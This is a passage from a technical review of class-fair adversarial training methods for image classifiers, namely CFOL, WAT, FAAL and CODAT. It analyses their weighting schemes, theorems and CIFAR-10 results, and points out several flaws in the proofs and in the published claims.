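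Part of the problem is a loose step in the proof. Half the draws follow $q$, so the loss weighted by $q$ is at most twice the loss on the sampled images, which contributes $2C$. The class player's regret adds $4\sqrt{KC\ln K}$. The proof rounds this up to $4C$, although for $C = 39{,}000$ and ten classes the regret term is only about 3,800, or 0.05 per round. Without the rounding, the first term would be 1.05 instead of 3, and the bound would still exceed 1.

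A more informative bound requires measured losses instead of an assumed mistake bound. Because $p$ is an equal blend of $q$ and uniform weights, the $q$-weighted loss is twice the sampled loss minus the average loss over the classes. If the sampled error were 55% and the class average 50%, the $q$-weighted error would be 60%. Adding the regret and the estimation noise would bound the worst class's average training error at about 71%. The class player can therefore have a meaningful guarantee on hard data, but this doesn't ensure that the model player will do well, because the measured losses may be high.

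The experiments also use a smaller step size than the theorem prescribes. Counting every image in 200 epochs as a draw gives about 10 million draws. If half of them are errors, the theorem prescribes a step size of about $10^{-4}$, roughly 50 times the value Pethick and colleagues used. They take the need for a smaller value as a sign that the mistake bound fails for some sequences, and say they rely instead on the sampling being "only mildly adversarial initially".

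### CFOL's results

Pethick and colleagues compared CFOL with ordinary adversarial training (ERM), FOL and labelled CVaR (LCVaR). LCVaR caps the weight of each class and gives the classes with the highest losses as much weight as the cap allows. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 7-step PGD, and their robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD.

| Method | Average robust accuracy | Two weakest classes | Worst class | Worst class, clean images |
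|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.4% | 24.0% | 23.5% | 63.3% |
| CFOL | 50.1% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 68.3% |
| LCVaR | 51.7% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 63.4% |
| FOL | 51.1% | 24.8% | 23.7% | 62.1% |

CFOL raised worst-class accuracy by 8.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.2. Most of the gain went to cats and deer, which rose to about the level of birds and dogs. Worst-class accuracy also improved on clean images. LCVaR's small effect is unsurprising because its best setting limited each class to 12.5% of the weight, barely above an equal share.

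ERM can achieve some of CFOL's gain in worst-class accuracy by stopping training at a different epoch. In the table, each network comes from the epoch with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When Pethick and colleagues instead chose the epoch with the best worst-class accuracy, worst-class accuracy rose to 28.6% for ERM and 32.6% for CFOL, which halved the difference to 4 points. ERM's average fell to 49.1%, slightly below CFOL's 49.4%.

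They also tried fixed weights. They trained a network once, applied a softmax to the negatives of its class accuracies, and trained again with classes drawn from a blend of the resulting probabilities and equal weights. Worst-class accuracy was only 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on the blend. This is weak evidence for adaptive weights, because the fixed ones were nearly equal. If the accuracies enter the softmax as fractions, a class at 23.5% gets only 1.7 times the weight of a class at 74%. With a half-and-half blend, the hardest class would have been about 11.5% of the training images instead of 10%.

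The next table gives CFOL's results in other settings. Unless noted otherwise, the model is a ResNet-18 and the attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette has ten classes of larger ones.

| Setting | Worst class, ERM | Worst class, CFOL | Average, ERM | Average, CFOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 12.6% | 20.7% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
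| CIFAR-10, budget 12/255 | 9.3% | 17.0% | 40.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 network | 19.4% | 30.7% | 48.0% | 46.1% |
| STL-10 | 5.9% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 37.6% |
| Imagenette, AutoAttack | 22.5% | 31.9% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 4.0% | 28.2% | 25.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 20.2% |

The AutoAttack result matters most for CIFAR-10, because it shows that CFOL's gain isn't an artefact of training and testing with similar attacks. The CFOL network in that row seems to differ from the one in the first table. Its clean accuracies match those of a run with a step size of $5\times10^{-6}$, which scored 30.0% on the worst class under PGD. If so, the stronger attack lowers worst-class accuracy by 9.3 points rather than 11.3.

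CFOL helps much less when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, it raised worst-class accuracy by 4 points, which is four test images, and lowered average accuracy by 3 points. One likely reason is that CFOL still draws half of its training images uniformly, so with 100 classes, the other half has to cover every class that is doing badly.

When classes are imbalanced, the blend can use either equal weights or the classes' shares of the training data. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest, ERM scored 21.4% on the worst class. CFOL scored 22.2% when it started from and blended with equal weights, and 25.9% when it used the training shares for both. Equal weights may have done worse because drawing a class of 500 images as often as one of 5,000 repeats the same few images many times.

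### How WAT sets its weights

Class weights had proved hard to set by hand, so Li and Liu designed WAT to learn them with Hedge. The class player has $K+1$ options: option 0 is the average loss, and options 1 to $K$ are the classes. All options start with weight $1/(K+1)$, and the network trains on the weighted sum of the corresponding TRADES losses. At the end of epoch $t$, WAT measures each option's loss on validation images, $L^{\text{val}}_k(\theta^t)$. It then computes the next epoch's weights, $w^{t+1}_k$, by applying the Hedge formula to the validation losses accumulated so far. The formula's sign is correct as printed in the paper, so options with high losses gain weight.

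Li and Liu take 300 images per class out of the CIFAR-10 training set for validation. Attacking these 3,000 images once per epoch adds about 6% to the number of images attacked, but it gives the class player the loss of every class, so WAT doesn't need importance-weighted estimates or forced exploration. Validation losses can also show that the network has memorized a class's training images without learning to recognize new ones, which may not be apparent from training losses. However, holding out images makes the training set smaller, and the estimates are poor on CIFAR-100, because averages over 30 validation images per class are about three times as noisy as averages over 300.

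Li and Liu add the average loss as an option so that the class player can choose ordinary training directly. On balanced data, this option spreads its weight $w_0$ evenly over the $K$ classes, so class $k$ has a total weight of $w_k + w_0/K$, which starts at 0.1 for each of ten classes. The average option keeps some weight on the easy classes, much like the uniform half of CFOL's draws, but this minimum shrinks over time. If $\eta = 0.1$ and the hardest class's loss exceeds the average by 0.5 in every epoch, the hardest class has 2.7 times the weight of the average option after 20 epochs and about 150 times after 100.

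The table sets out how the two algorithms differ.

| | CFOL | WAT |
|---|---|---|
| Class player's algorithm | Exp3 | Hedge |
| Class player's loss | 0–1 error on attacked training images | TRADES loss on attacked validation images |
| Weight updates | Every batch | Every epoch |
| How class weights enter training | Sampling | Weighted loss |
| Minimum weight with ten classes | 5%, fixed | $w_0/10$, usually falling |

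### WAT's theorem

Li and Liu's Theorem 1 has two premises. All validation losses lie between 0 and 1, and for some $\eta \le 1/2$, each option's average loss over the $T$ epochs is at least $1/(1-\eta)$ times its lowest loss in any epoch. The conclusion is

$$\max_k \min_t L^{\text{val}}_k(\theta^t) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=0}^{K} w^t_k L^{\text{val}}_k(\theta^t) + \frac{\ln(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

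The left side of the theorem's bound takes each class's lowest loss over the epochs, and then the highest of these minima. Li and Liu read this as a bound on "the worst-class cost of the best classifier", but that would require taking the maximum over classes before the minimum over epochs. Suppose two epochs give class losses of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Each class has a loss of 0.2 in one epoch, so the left side is 0.2, yet both models have a worst-class loss of 0.8. A user who deploys one network needs a bound on $\min_t \max_k L^{\text{val}}_k(\theta^t)$, which is never smaller than the left side and can be much larger.

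The paper's rule for choosing the final model has the same flaw. As printed, it takes the maximum over classes of the minimum over epochs, so it selects a class rather than a network. The obvious correction is to keep the epoch whose largest validation class loss is lowest. In the example, the two epochs tie under the corrected rule, and the theorem does not guarantee that either is good.

The proof contains a better result than the theorem. Just before its last step, it shows for every class $k$ that

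$$\frac{1-\eta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L^{\text{val}}_k(\theta^t) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=0}^{K} w^t_j L^{\text{val}}_j(\theta^t) + \frac{\ln(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

This bounds the worst-class loss of a random draw from the $T$ models, the same kind of mixture as in the general theory. The bound doesn't need the second premise. In the two-epoch example, the mixture has a loss of 0.5 on both classes. Li and Liu then use the second premise to replace each class's average loss with its minimum, which loses the information about how each model does on all classes at once.

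With ten classes, 100 epochs and $\eta = 0.1$, the last term is 0.24. If the weighted loss averages 0.5, the mixture's worst-class loss is at most $(0.5+0.24)/0.9 \approx 0.82$. A larger $\eta$ shrinks the last term but also the divisor $1-\eta$, so Li and Liu's remark that a larger $\eta$ tightens their bound does not always hold for the mixture. Here, $\eta = 0.5$ would raise the mixture's bound to 1.10, and the best $\eta$ is close to 0.2.

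The TRADES loss adds another complication because it has no upper limit. If the validation losses never exceed some number $B$, dividing them by $B$ restores the first premise, but the step size on the rescaled losses becomes $\eta B$, which must be at most 1/2. The bound therefore covers a step size of 0.1 for losses up to 5, but a step size of 0.5 only for losses up to 1. As with CFOL, the bound takes the weighted loss as given and does not imply that the network will make it small.

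### WAT's results

Li and Liu compared WAT with TRADES, the cost-sensitive method of Benz and colleagues, and two versions of FRL. FRL-RW changes only the loss weights, and FRL-RWRM also changes the perturbation margins. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Average, 100-step PGD | Worst class, 100-step PGD | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
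| TRADES | 51.7% | 25.2% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| FRL-RW | 49.0% | 30.8% | 46.1% | 25.4% |
| FRL-RWRM | 49.2% | 32.0% | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive | 43.3% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| WAT | 49.1% | 36.6% | 46.0% | 30.1% |

Under AutoAttack, WAT's worst-class accuracy was 8.4 points higher than that of TRADES, and its average accuracy was 2.6 points lower. WAT beat the cost-sensitive method by only 0.9 points on the worst class, or nine test images, but by almost 6 points on average. Its average was about equal to FRL's, and its worst-class accuracy was at least 4 points higher. Results under AutoAttack were similar with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, where worst-class accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.7% and average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1%. On CIFAR-100, WAT's smallest worst-class lead over the other methods was one point under each attack, which is a single test image.

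The TRADES baseline is stronger than Li and Liu's preprint suggests. Under 20-step PGD, the preprint gives TRADES 23% accuracy on the worst class and 46% on average, while the conference version gives 25.6% and 51.9%. The conference figures agree better with the table.

Li and Liu combine the two accuracies in one number, $\rho$, which is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. Under AutoAttack, WAT raises worst-class accuracy by 38.7% and lowers average accuracy by 5.3%, both relative to the baseline, so $\rho = 0.33$. They prefer $\rho$ to the variance across classes, which was lowest for the cost-sensitive method despite its poor average. But $\rho$ depends heavily on how weak the baseline is. On CIFAR-100 under the CW attack, FRL-RW scored 0.90 even though it raised worst-class accuracy only from 1% to 2%, a difference of one test image,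 and lowered the average by 2.5 points.

The same dependence makes $\rho$ unsuitable for comparing CFOL with WAT. CFOL's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 give a $\rho$ of 0.60, nearly double WAT's, although its worst-class accuracy was only 20.7% against WAT's 30.1%. CFOL's baseline was ordinary adversarial training, with 12.6% on the worst class, while WAT's was TRADES, with 21.7%. The two methods did about equally well in percentage points relative to these baselines. CFOL gained 8.1 on the worst class and lost 2.0 on average, while WAT gained 8.4 and lost 2.6. Most of WAT's higher final accuracy came from TRADES.

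## Limited uncertainty sets: FAAL and CODAT

CFOL and WAT change the class weights gradually, so their weights reflect the losses of many rounds. FAAL and CODAT instead compute new worst-case class weights for every batch. If the weights were unlimited, each batch would train the network on only one class, which on CIFAR-10 makes up about 13 of the 128 images in a batch, and the next batch might train it on a different class. To prevent this, both methods limit how far the class weights can be from equal.

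The limit changes the objective. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of allowed weights, and let

$$V(\theta) = \max_{p\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_{k=1}^K p_k L_k(\theta)$$

This value lies between the average risk and the worst-class risk. If any single class can reach a weight of $c$ in $\mathcal{W}$, and no loss is negative, then $cL_k \le V$ for every class, so the worst-class risk is at most $V/c$. This bound is 1.7 times $V$ when $c=0.57$, as in FAAL, and 3.8 times $V$ when $c=0.26$, as in CODAT.

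As with CFOL's blend, restricting the weights to $\mathcal{W}$ does not reduce worst-class performance if the least-favourable weights lie inside $\mathcal{W}$, as they do for both methods in the two-class Gaussian example. This is less likely with ten classes. If the least-favourable weights on CIFAR-10 were 1/4 for each of the four hard classes and zero for the rest, the published settings of CFOL, FAAL and CODAT would all exclude them. In that case, the restriction lowers worst-class performance somewhat but improves the average.

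### CVaR, KL and chi-squared limits

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Applied to classes, it puts a cap on each weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{p\in\Delta_K} \sum_{k=1}^K p_k L_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k \le \frac{1}{\alpha K}$$

The worst weights give each class the full cap, in order from highest loss to lowest, until the weights add up to one. At $\alpha = 1$ all weights are equal, and at $\alpha = 1/K$ the objective is the worst-class risk.

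Suppose ten classes have risks 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.48. With $\alpha=0.2$, no class can have more than half the weight, so CVaR is the mean of the two highest risks, 0.75.

A divergence limit restricts the distance from equal weights as a whole instead of capping each weight. For the KL divergence, the distance depends on the order of the two distributions. With $\mathcal{U}$ for equal weights, the two versions are

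$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},p) = \sum_{k=1}^K \frac1K \ln\frac{1/K}{p_k}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,\mathcal{U}) = \sum_{k=1}^K p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{1/K}$$

FAAL limits the class weights $p$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},p) \le \tau$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution. This divergence becomes infinite when any class has zero weight, so the limit keeps every weight positive. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,\mathcal{U})$, never exceeds $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes, so any limit above that allows all weights.

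The chi-squared divergence measures squared differences:

$$\chi^2(p,\mathcal{U}) = \sum_{k=1}^K \frac{(p_k - 1/K)^2}{1/K}$$

CODAT requires the class weights $p$ to satisfy $\chi^2(p,\mathcal{U}) \le \eta$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. Putting all the weight on one class gives a divergence of $K-1$, or 9 for ten classes. CODAT's $\eta$ and FAAL's $\tau$ are both radii of uncertainty sets and are unrelated to the step sizes of CFOL and WAT.

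Each limit distributes the weights differently. Under FAAL's KL limit, the Lagrange conditions give $p_k = c/(\nu - L_k)$, where $c$ and $\nu$ are constants. Because $\nu$ is slightly above the highest loss, the weight rises steeply for the hardest class. With $\tau=0.5$, the class with a risk of 0.8 in the example gets a weight of 0.52, the class at 0.7 gets 0.13, and each class at 0.3 gets 0.03. The reversed KL limit makes the weights exponential in the losses, as in Hedge, and gives 0.39, 0.22 and 0.02 for the same classes. Under a chi-squared limit, the weights increase linearly with the loss.

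For small radii, the KL divergence in either direction is about half the chi-squared divergence. A KL limit of 0.5 therefore corresponds roughly to a chi-squared limit of 1, more than three times CODAT's usual 0.3.

Under all these limits, adding a constant to every class loss, or multiplying every loss by the same positive number, doesn't change the worst weights. If the ten risks were a hundred times closer together, the hardest class would still have a weight of 0.52 under FAAL's limit, whereas Hedge would react much less to such small differences. FAAL's and CODAT's weights therefore don't become equal again as the gaps between the classes shrink, and when the classes in a batch differ mainly by chance, chance determines which class gets the most weight.

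### CFOL and CVaR

CFOL has a limit of its own, because it draws part of each batch uniformly. Pethick and colleagues show how this limit relates to CVaR. Every class has a weight of at least $\gamma/K$, so the other $K-1$ classes together always have at least $(K-1)\gamma/K$. That leaves at most

$$p_k \le 1 - \frac{(K-1)\gamma}{K}$$

for any one class. Setting this equal to the CVaR cap, $1/(\alpha K)$, gives

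$$\alpha = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)K + \gamma}$$

For ten classes and $\gamma=1/2$, the cap is 0.55 and $\alpha$ is about 0.18.

The CFOL and CVaR sets have the same cap on class weights, but the CVaR set is larger because it has no minimum weight. In the ten-class example, the worst-case weights in the CFOL set are 0.55 for the hardest class and 0.05 for each of the others, which gives a weighted risk of 0.64. In the CVaR set, they are 0.55 for the hardest class, 0.45 for the next hardest and zero for the other eight, which gives a weighted risk of 0.755.

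Pethick and colleagues remark that if the minimum weight is there only to make learning practical, one might as well minimize CVaR, whose larger uncertainty set could even give a more robust model. They caution, however, that the optimization gets harder as $\alpha$ shrinks, and that the matching $\alpha$ is very small when there are many classes (about 0.02 for a hundred). They also caution that CVaR and CFOL can train very differently, because CVaR computed on batches is known for high variance, which CFOL's uniform draws prevent.

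CVaR over classes is the labelled CVaR (LCVaR) of the CFOL experiments. Ziyu Xu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind FRL, proposed it in 2020 for data with unequal class sizes and tested it with full passes over the data. Pethick and colleagues adapted it to batches. One can sort the class losses in a batch as described above, or use an equivalent formula that needs no explicit weights:

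$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\lambda \Big\{\lambda + \frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{k=1}^K \max(L_k - \lambda,\, 0)\Big\}$$

Only classes with losses above the threshold $\lambda$ contribute. In the example with $\alpha=0.2$, a threshold of 0.7 gives $0.7 + 0.1/2 = 0.75$, the same as before. Gradient descent can lower $\lambda$ and the model's loss together during training.

LCVaR's small effect in those experiments is weak evidence about the CVaR set that matches CFOL, because LCVaR's cap of 12.5% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.8$, while the matching set has $\alpha = 0.18$.

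### How far the weights can move

The table compares the limits for ten classes. It also gives the largest total weight that any four classes can have, because CIFAR-10 has four hard classes.

| Method | Setting | Most weight for one class | Most weight for four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| LCVaR | cap of 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| CODAT, ResNet-18 | $\eta=0.3$ | 0.26 | 0.67 |
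| CODAT, WideResNet-34-10 | $\eta=0.8$ | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| CFOL | $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| FAAL | $\tau=0.5$ | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The chi-squared limit allows a maximum weight of $1/K + \sqrt{\eta(K-1)}/K$ on one class, which gives CODAT's figures. FAAL's figure assumes the direction $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},p)$, which matches the paper's notation and is necessary for its theorem. With the arguments reversed, the maximum weight would be just under 0.50.

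The methods rank differently in the two columns. CFOL allows twice as much weight as CODAT at $\eta=0.3$ on a single class, but almost the same weight on four classes. CFOL has half of the weight to distribute regardless of how many classes are hard, whereas CODAT's divergence limit allows more extra weight in total when several classes share it. On a dataset with one very hard class, CODAT would therefore emphasize that class much less than CFOL. The difference should be smaller on CIFAR-10.

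The limits that FAAL and CFOL place on one class's weight change differently as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, FAAL uses $\tau=0.05$, which lets one class reach about 8% of the weight, eight times an equal share. CFOL with $\gamma=1/2$ still lets one class reach 50.5%.

### FAAL's three phases

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* divides each training step into three phases:

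1. Attack every image in the batch with PGD.
2. Compute an average loss for each class in the batch and find the class weights $w$ that maximize the weighted sum of these averages, subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U},w)\le\tau$.
3. Update the network with the gradient of the weighted cross-entropy

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^B K\,w_{y_i}\,\ell_i$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of attacked image $i$, whose class is $y_i$. The factor $K$ gives each image a weight of 1 when the class weights are equal, as in the reweighted version of CFOL. With $\tau=0$ the class weights are always equal, and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Since only the second phase is new, one can add it to TRADES or other training methods without changing their attacks or losses.

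The second phase is a convex problem in $K$ variables. FAAL solves it in every batch with cvxpy, a general-purpose convex optimization library. This takes little time compared with the attacks. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 2.69 minutes with FAAL, 2.63 with TRADES and 2.88 with WAT. Unlike WAT, FAAL needs no validation images.

FAAL sets the class weights with a margin loss instead of the cross-entropy. If $z_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$, the margin loss of an image is

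$$\max_{j\ne y} z_j - z_y$$

The margin loss lies between $-1$ and 1, and is positive when the network misclassifies the image and negative when it does not. A confident mistake with probabilities of 0.001 for the true class and 0.9 for a wrong one has a margin loss of 0.90 and a cross-entropy of 6.9. With the margin loss, a few such images therefore no longer dominate a class's average. In fine-tuning tests reported in the supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, the margin loss also led to smaller differences between classes than the cross-entropy did.

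The margin loss still differs from the error rate. Suppose the network misclassifies every image of one class by a margin of 0.05. In another class, it misclassifies half the images by 0.6 and gets the other half right by 0.2. The average margin loss is 0.05 for the first class and 0.20 for the second, so the second class gets more weight even though its error rate is half that of the first.

As with CFOL, the class player and the model player use different losses. The weights that are worst for the margin loss need not be worst for the cross-entropy, so the update isn't a gradient step on the worst weighted cross-entropy within the KL limit.

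A batch may also lack some classes. This almost never happens with ten classes and 128 images, but with a hundred classes a random batch of that size misses about 28 of them. FAAL sets the margin loss of a missing class to $-1$, as if the network had classified it perfectly. The class then gets very little weight, but its loss still widens the spread of losses that the solver uses to compute the other weights.

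### Two epochs of fine-tuning

FAAL's most striking results come from fine-tuning networks already trained for robustness. The table shows the effect of two epochs of fine-tuning on WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\tau=0.5$. Each cell gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. For the last column, fine-tuning also used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

| Original training | Before fine-tuning | After FAAL | After FAAL with AWP |
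|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.5%, 24.4% | 50.8%, 35.7% | 52.5%, 36.9% |
| TRADES | 52.5%, 23.2% | 50.9%, 35.3% | 52.5%, 35.4% |
| MART | 51.0%, 22.0% | 48.6%, 34.0% | 50.3%, 36.4% |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.2%, 25.8% | 49.9%, 30.6% | 53.9%, 37.0% |

For the PGD-trained network, worst-class accuracy rose by 11.3 points and average accuracy fell by 1.7, which is a good trade. For the network trained with TRADES and AWP, worst-class accuracy rose by only 4.8 points and average accuracy fell by 6.3. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* claims in its abstract to achieve fairness without compromising overall accuracy, but the TRADES and AWP result does not fit that claim.

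The class weights are probably not the only cause of the 6.3-point loss. By default, FAAL fine-tunes with plain PGD training, so the network also lost the TRADES penalty and AWP that had made it the most robust of the four. Its average accuracy on clean images rose from 85.4% to 87.0%, which fits a move away from TRADES. When the fine-tuning included AWP, the average fell by only 2.3 points and the worst class gained 11.2. Fine-tuning for two epochs with equal class weights and the same learning rates would separate the effect of the weights from that of the new training method. The supplement has a close substitute for the network trained with TRADES alone, a plot of results for $\tau$ from 0 to 1. As $\tau$ grew, worst-class accuracy tended to rise and the average tended to fall, so the class weights did have an effect of their own.

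FRL, the earlier fine-tuning method, took 80 epochs. On the PGD-trained network, the FRL setting that did better on the worst class, out of two, reached 33.1% on that class and 47.0% on average, both below FAAL's results. On the TRADES network, FRL matched FAAL on the worst class, at 35.4%, and was about a percentage point lower on average.

More fine-tuning made little difference. Four, six and eight epochs on the PGD-trained network gave worst-class accuracies of 34.0%, 35.8% and 34.9%. The supplement also reports that two epochs of WAT raised worst-class accuracy only to 25.2%. But WAT starts with equal weights and updates them once per epoch, so they could change only once during the test. This shows that WAT is slow, but doesn't establish that its weights are worse.

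The gain also depends on the starting point. In a smaller network, a PGD-trained Preact-ResNet-18, worst-class accuracy rose from 12.9% to 31.1%, while average accuracy fell from 47.4% to 45.5%. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning a TRADES network raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, a difference of one test image, and lowered the average from 23.6% to 21.9%.

### FAAL's theorem

The theoretical case for the KL limit rests on Theorem 1 of *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}}$ be the worst weighted loss on the observed data and $\mathcal{L}$ the mean of the class losses on a test distribution with an unknown shift in its classes. For $n$ observed samples, the theorem states that

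$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}} > \mathcal{L}\big) \ge 1 - e^{-\tau n + O(n)}$$

As printed, this bound guarantees nothing, because $O(n)$ can be any term that grows at most linearly in $n$. If that term were $2\tau n$, the exponent would be $+\tau n$ and the right side would be a large negative number.

The supplement takes its lemma, with the same exponent, from Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*. Their result has a much smaller extra term. Draw $n$ independent samples from an unknown distribution $P$ over $d$ possible outcomes, and let $\hat P_n$ be the observed frequencies. Then

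$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n, P) > r\big) \le (n+1)^d e^{-rn} = e^{-rn + d\ln(n+1)}$$

The extra term grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so the main term eventually exceeds it. With ten outcomes and $r=0.5$, the bound drops below 1 at 91 samples and is negligible by 1,000. With a hundred outcomes and $r=0.05$, it doesn't drop below 1 until nearly 20,000 samples. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, prove a related guarantee for adversarial training in which the extra term is bounded by a constant. The $O(n)$ in FAAL's theorem therefore looks like a copying error.

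Correcting the exponent doesn't fix the theorem, because the lemma concerns the frequencies of independent samples from the distribution one wants to protect against. FAAL's proof uses equal class weights as these frequencies and the class weights $w$ as the possible distributions. But CIFAR-10 has equal classes because its makers chose 5,000 training images for each, not because they sampled classes from a shifted test distribution. Such a dataset contains no evidence about a later shift, however large $n$ is.

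What the theorem could mean depends on what differs between training and testing:

- If nothing differs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}} \ge \mathcal{L}$ is always true. Equal weights are within the limit, so the worst weighted loss is at least the average. No probability is involved.
- If the class proportions change, the worst weighted loss still covers any change within the KL limit, again with certainty. It need not cover a larger one. A test set consisting only of cats is infinitely far from equal weights, and its loss can exceed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAL}}$.
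- If the test images are harder than the training images, every class loss can rise at once. Reweighting the old class losses may then not be enough.

Bennouna and colleagues do address the third of these cases. Their KL limit applies to single examples, and they give some weight to the largest loss any possible example could have, because a finite sample may miss the worst ones. In practice, they approximate this loss by the largest in the batch. They aimed to reduce overfitting in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error rose between the best epoch and the last by 7.2 points with ordinary PGD training and by 1.8 points with their method. These results support the KL limit as a guard against sampling error, but they do not measure gaps between classes.

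The choice of KL direction also comes from this setting. Van Parys and colleagues prefer $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n,P)$ because the reversed version leaves out every outcome missing from the sample. When the outcomes are classes with thousands of images each, no outcome is missing, so the direction matters only for its effect on the weights.

The supplement tests an unknown shift using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corrupted images. Compared with TRADES alone, FAAL combined with TRADES raised worst-class accuracy under Gaussian noise from 57.3% to 62.4%, but lowered it under motion blur from 60.3% to 52.3%. The corruptions change the images but leave the class proportions equal, so these results don't measure performance under the class shift that the KL limit describes.

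### CODAT's closed form

CODAT replaces the KL limit with a chi-squared limit, which makes a solver unnecessary. Write each class weight as $p_k = (1+u_k)/K$, so that $u_k$ is its relative departure from an equal share. The weights add up to one if $\sum_k u_k = 0$, and the chi-squared limit becomes $\frac1K\sum_k u_k^2 \le \eta$. With $\bar L$ for the mean class risk and $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ for the variance across classes, the weighted risk is

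$$\sum_{k=1}^K p_k L_k = \bar L + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K u_k (L_k - \bar L) \le \bar L + \sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It holds with equality when the departures are proportional to $L_k - \bar L$, which gives the weights

$$p_k^* = \frac1K\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{L_k-\bar L}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L)}}\right)$$

Zhi and colleagues derive the same formulas with Lagrange multipliers. In each batch, CODAT attacks the images, averages the cross-entropy within each class, and takes a gradient step on $\bar L + \sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}$. The ten risks in the example have a variance of 0.0276, so with $\eta=0.3$ the objective is $0.48 + 0.091 = 0.571$. The hardest class has a weight of 0.21.

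One step of CODAT is the same as computing the weights, holding them fixed and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss, because differentiating the objective with respect to $L_k$ gives exactly $p_k^*$. This makes the difference from earlier methods smaller than it sounds when Zhi and colleagues argue that those methods calculate weights and train the model in separate steps, whereas the closed form optimizes both jointly. CODAT's advantage over FAAL is that both players use the cross-entropy, so every step follows the gradient of a single objective. At $\eta=0.3$, CODAT can never give one class a weight above 0.26, although Zhi and colleagues describe it as fully exploring the weight space.

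### When the weights turn negative

The derivation above never required the weights to be nonnegative. Zhi and colleagues state the requirement at the start of their proof but leave it out when they solve for the weights. The omission makes no difference as long as $p_k^* \ge 0$ for the easiest class, which means

$$\eta \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{(\bar L - \min_k L_k)^2}$$

For the ten example risks, the right side is $0.0276/0.18^2 \approx 0.85$. The table shows the weights below and above this threshold. The last column gives the true worst case when every weight must be at least zero.

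| Class risk | $\eta=0.3$ | $\eta=0.8$ | $\eta=2$, CODAT's formula | $\eta=2$, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (three classes) | 0.041 | 0.003 | −0.053 | 0 |
| 0.4 (two classes) | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 0.5 (two classes) | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.202 | 0.176 |
| 0.7 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.287 | 0.297 |
| 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.272 | 0.372 | 0.418 |
| Weighted risk | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.715 | 0.702 |

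At $\eta=2$ the formula overstates the worst case by only 0.013, but the error in the gradient is more serious, because training raises the loss on any class with a negative weight. If the risk of the three easiest classes rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and nothing else changes, the model is worse, but CODAT's objective improves from 0.715 to 0.708. The exact objective stays at 0.702. Variance penalties have the same flaw, as described earlier, and the limit on the weights was supposed to avoid it.

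The threshold depends on the pattern of risks. The formula is valid up to $\eta = 9$ when one class is hard and the other nine are equally easy, but only up to $1/9$ when one is easy and the other nine are equally hard. For example, if nine classes have a risk of 0.5 and one has 0.2, CODAT's usual setting of 0.3 gives the easy class a weight of −0.06. For ten evenly spaced risks, the threshold is 0.41, below the 0.8 that Zhi and colleagues chose for WideResNet-34-10. Negative weights are therefore possible at both published settings, depending on the class losses in each batch. Zhi and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ up to 2 and attributed the poor results at large values to excessive conservatism, but negative weights could also contribute, because they train the model to do worse on easy classes.

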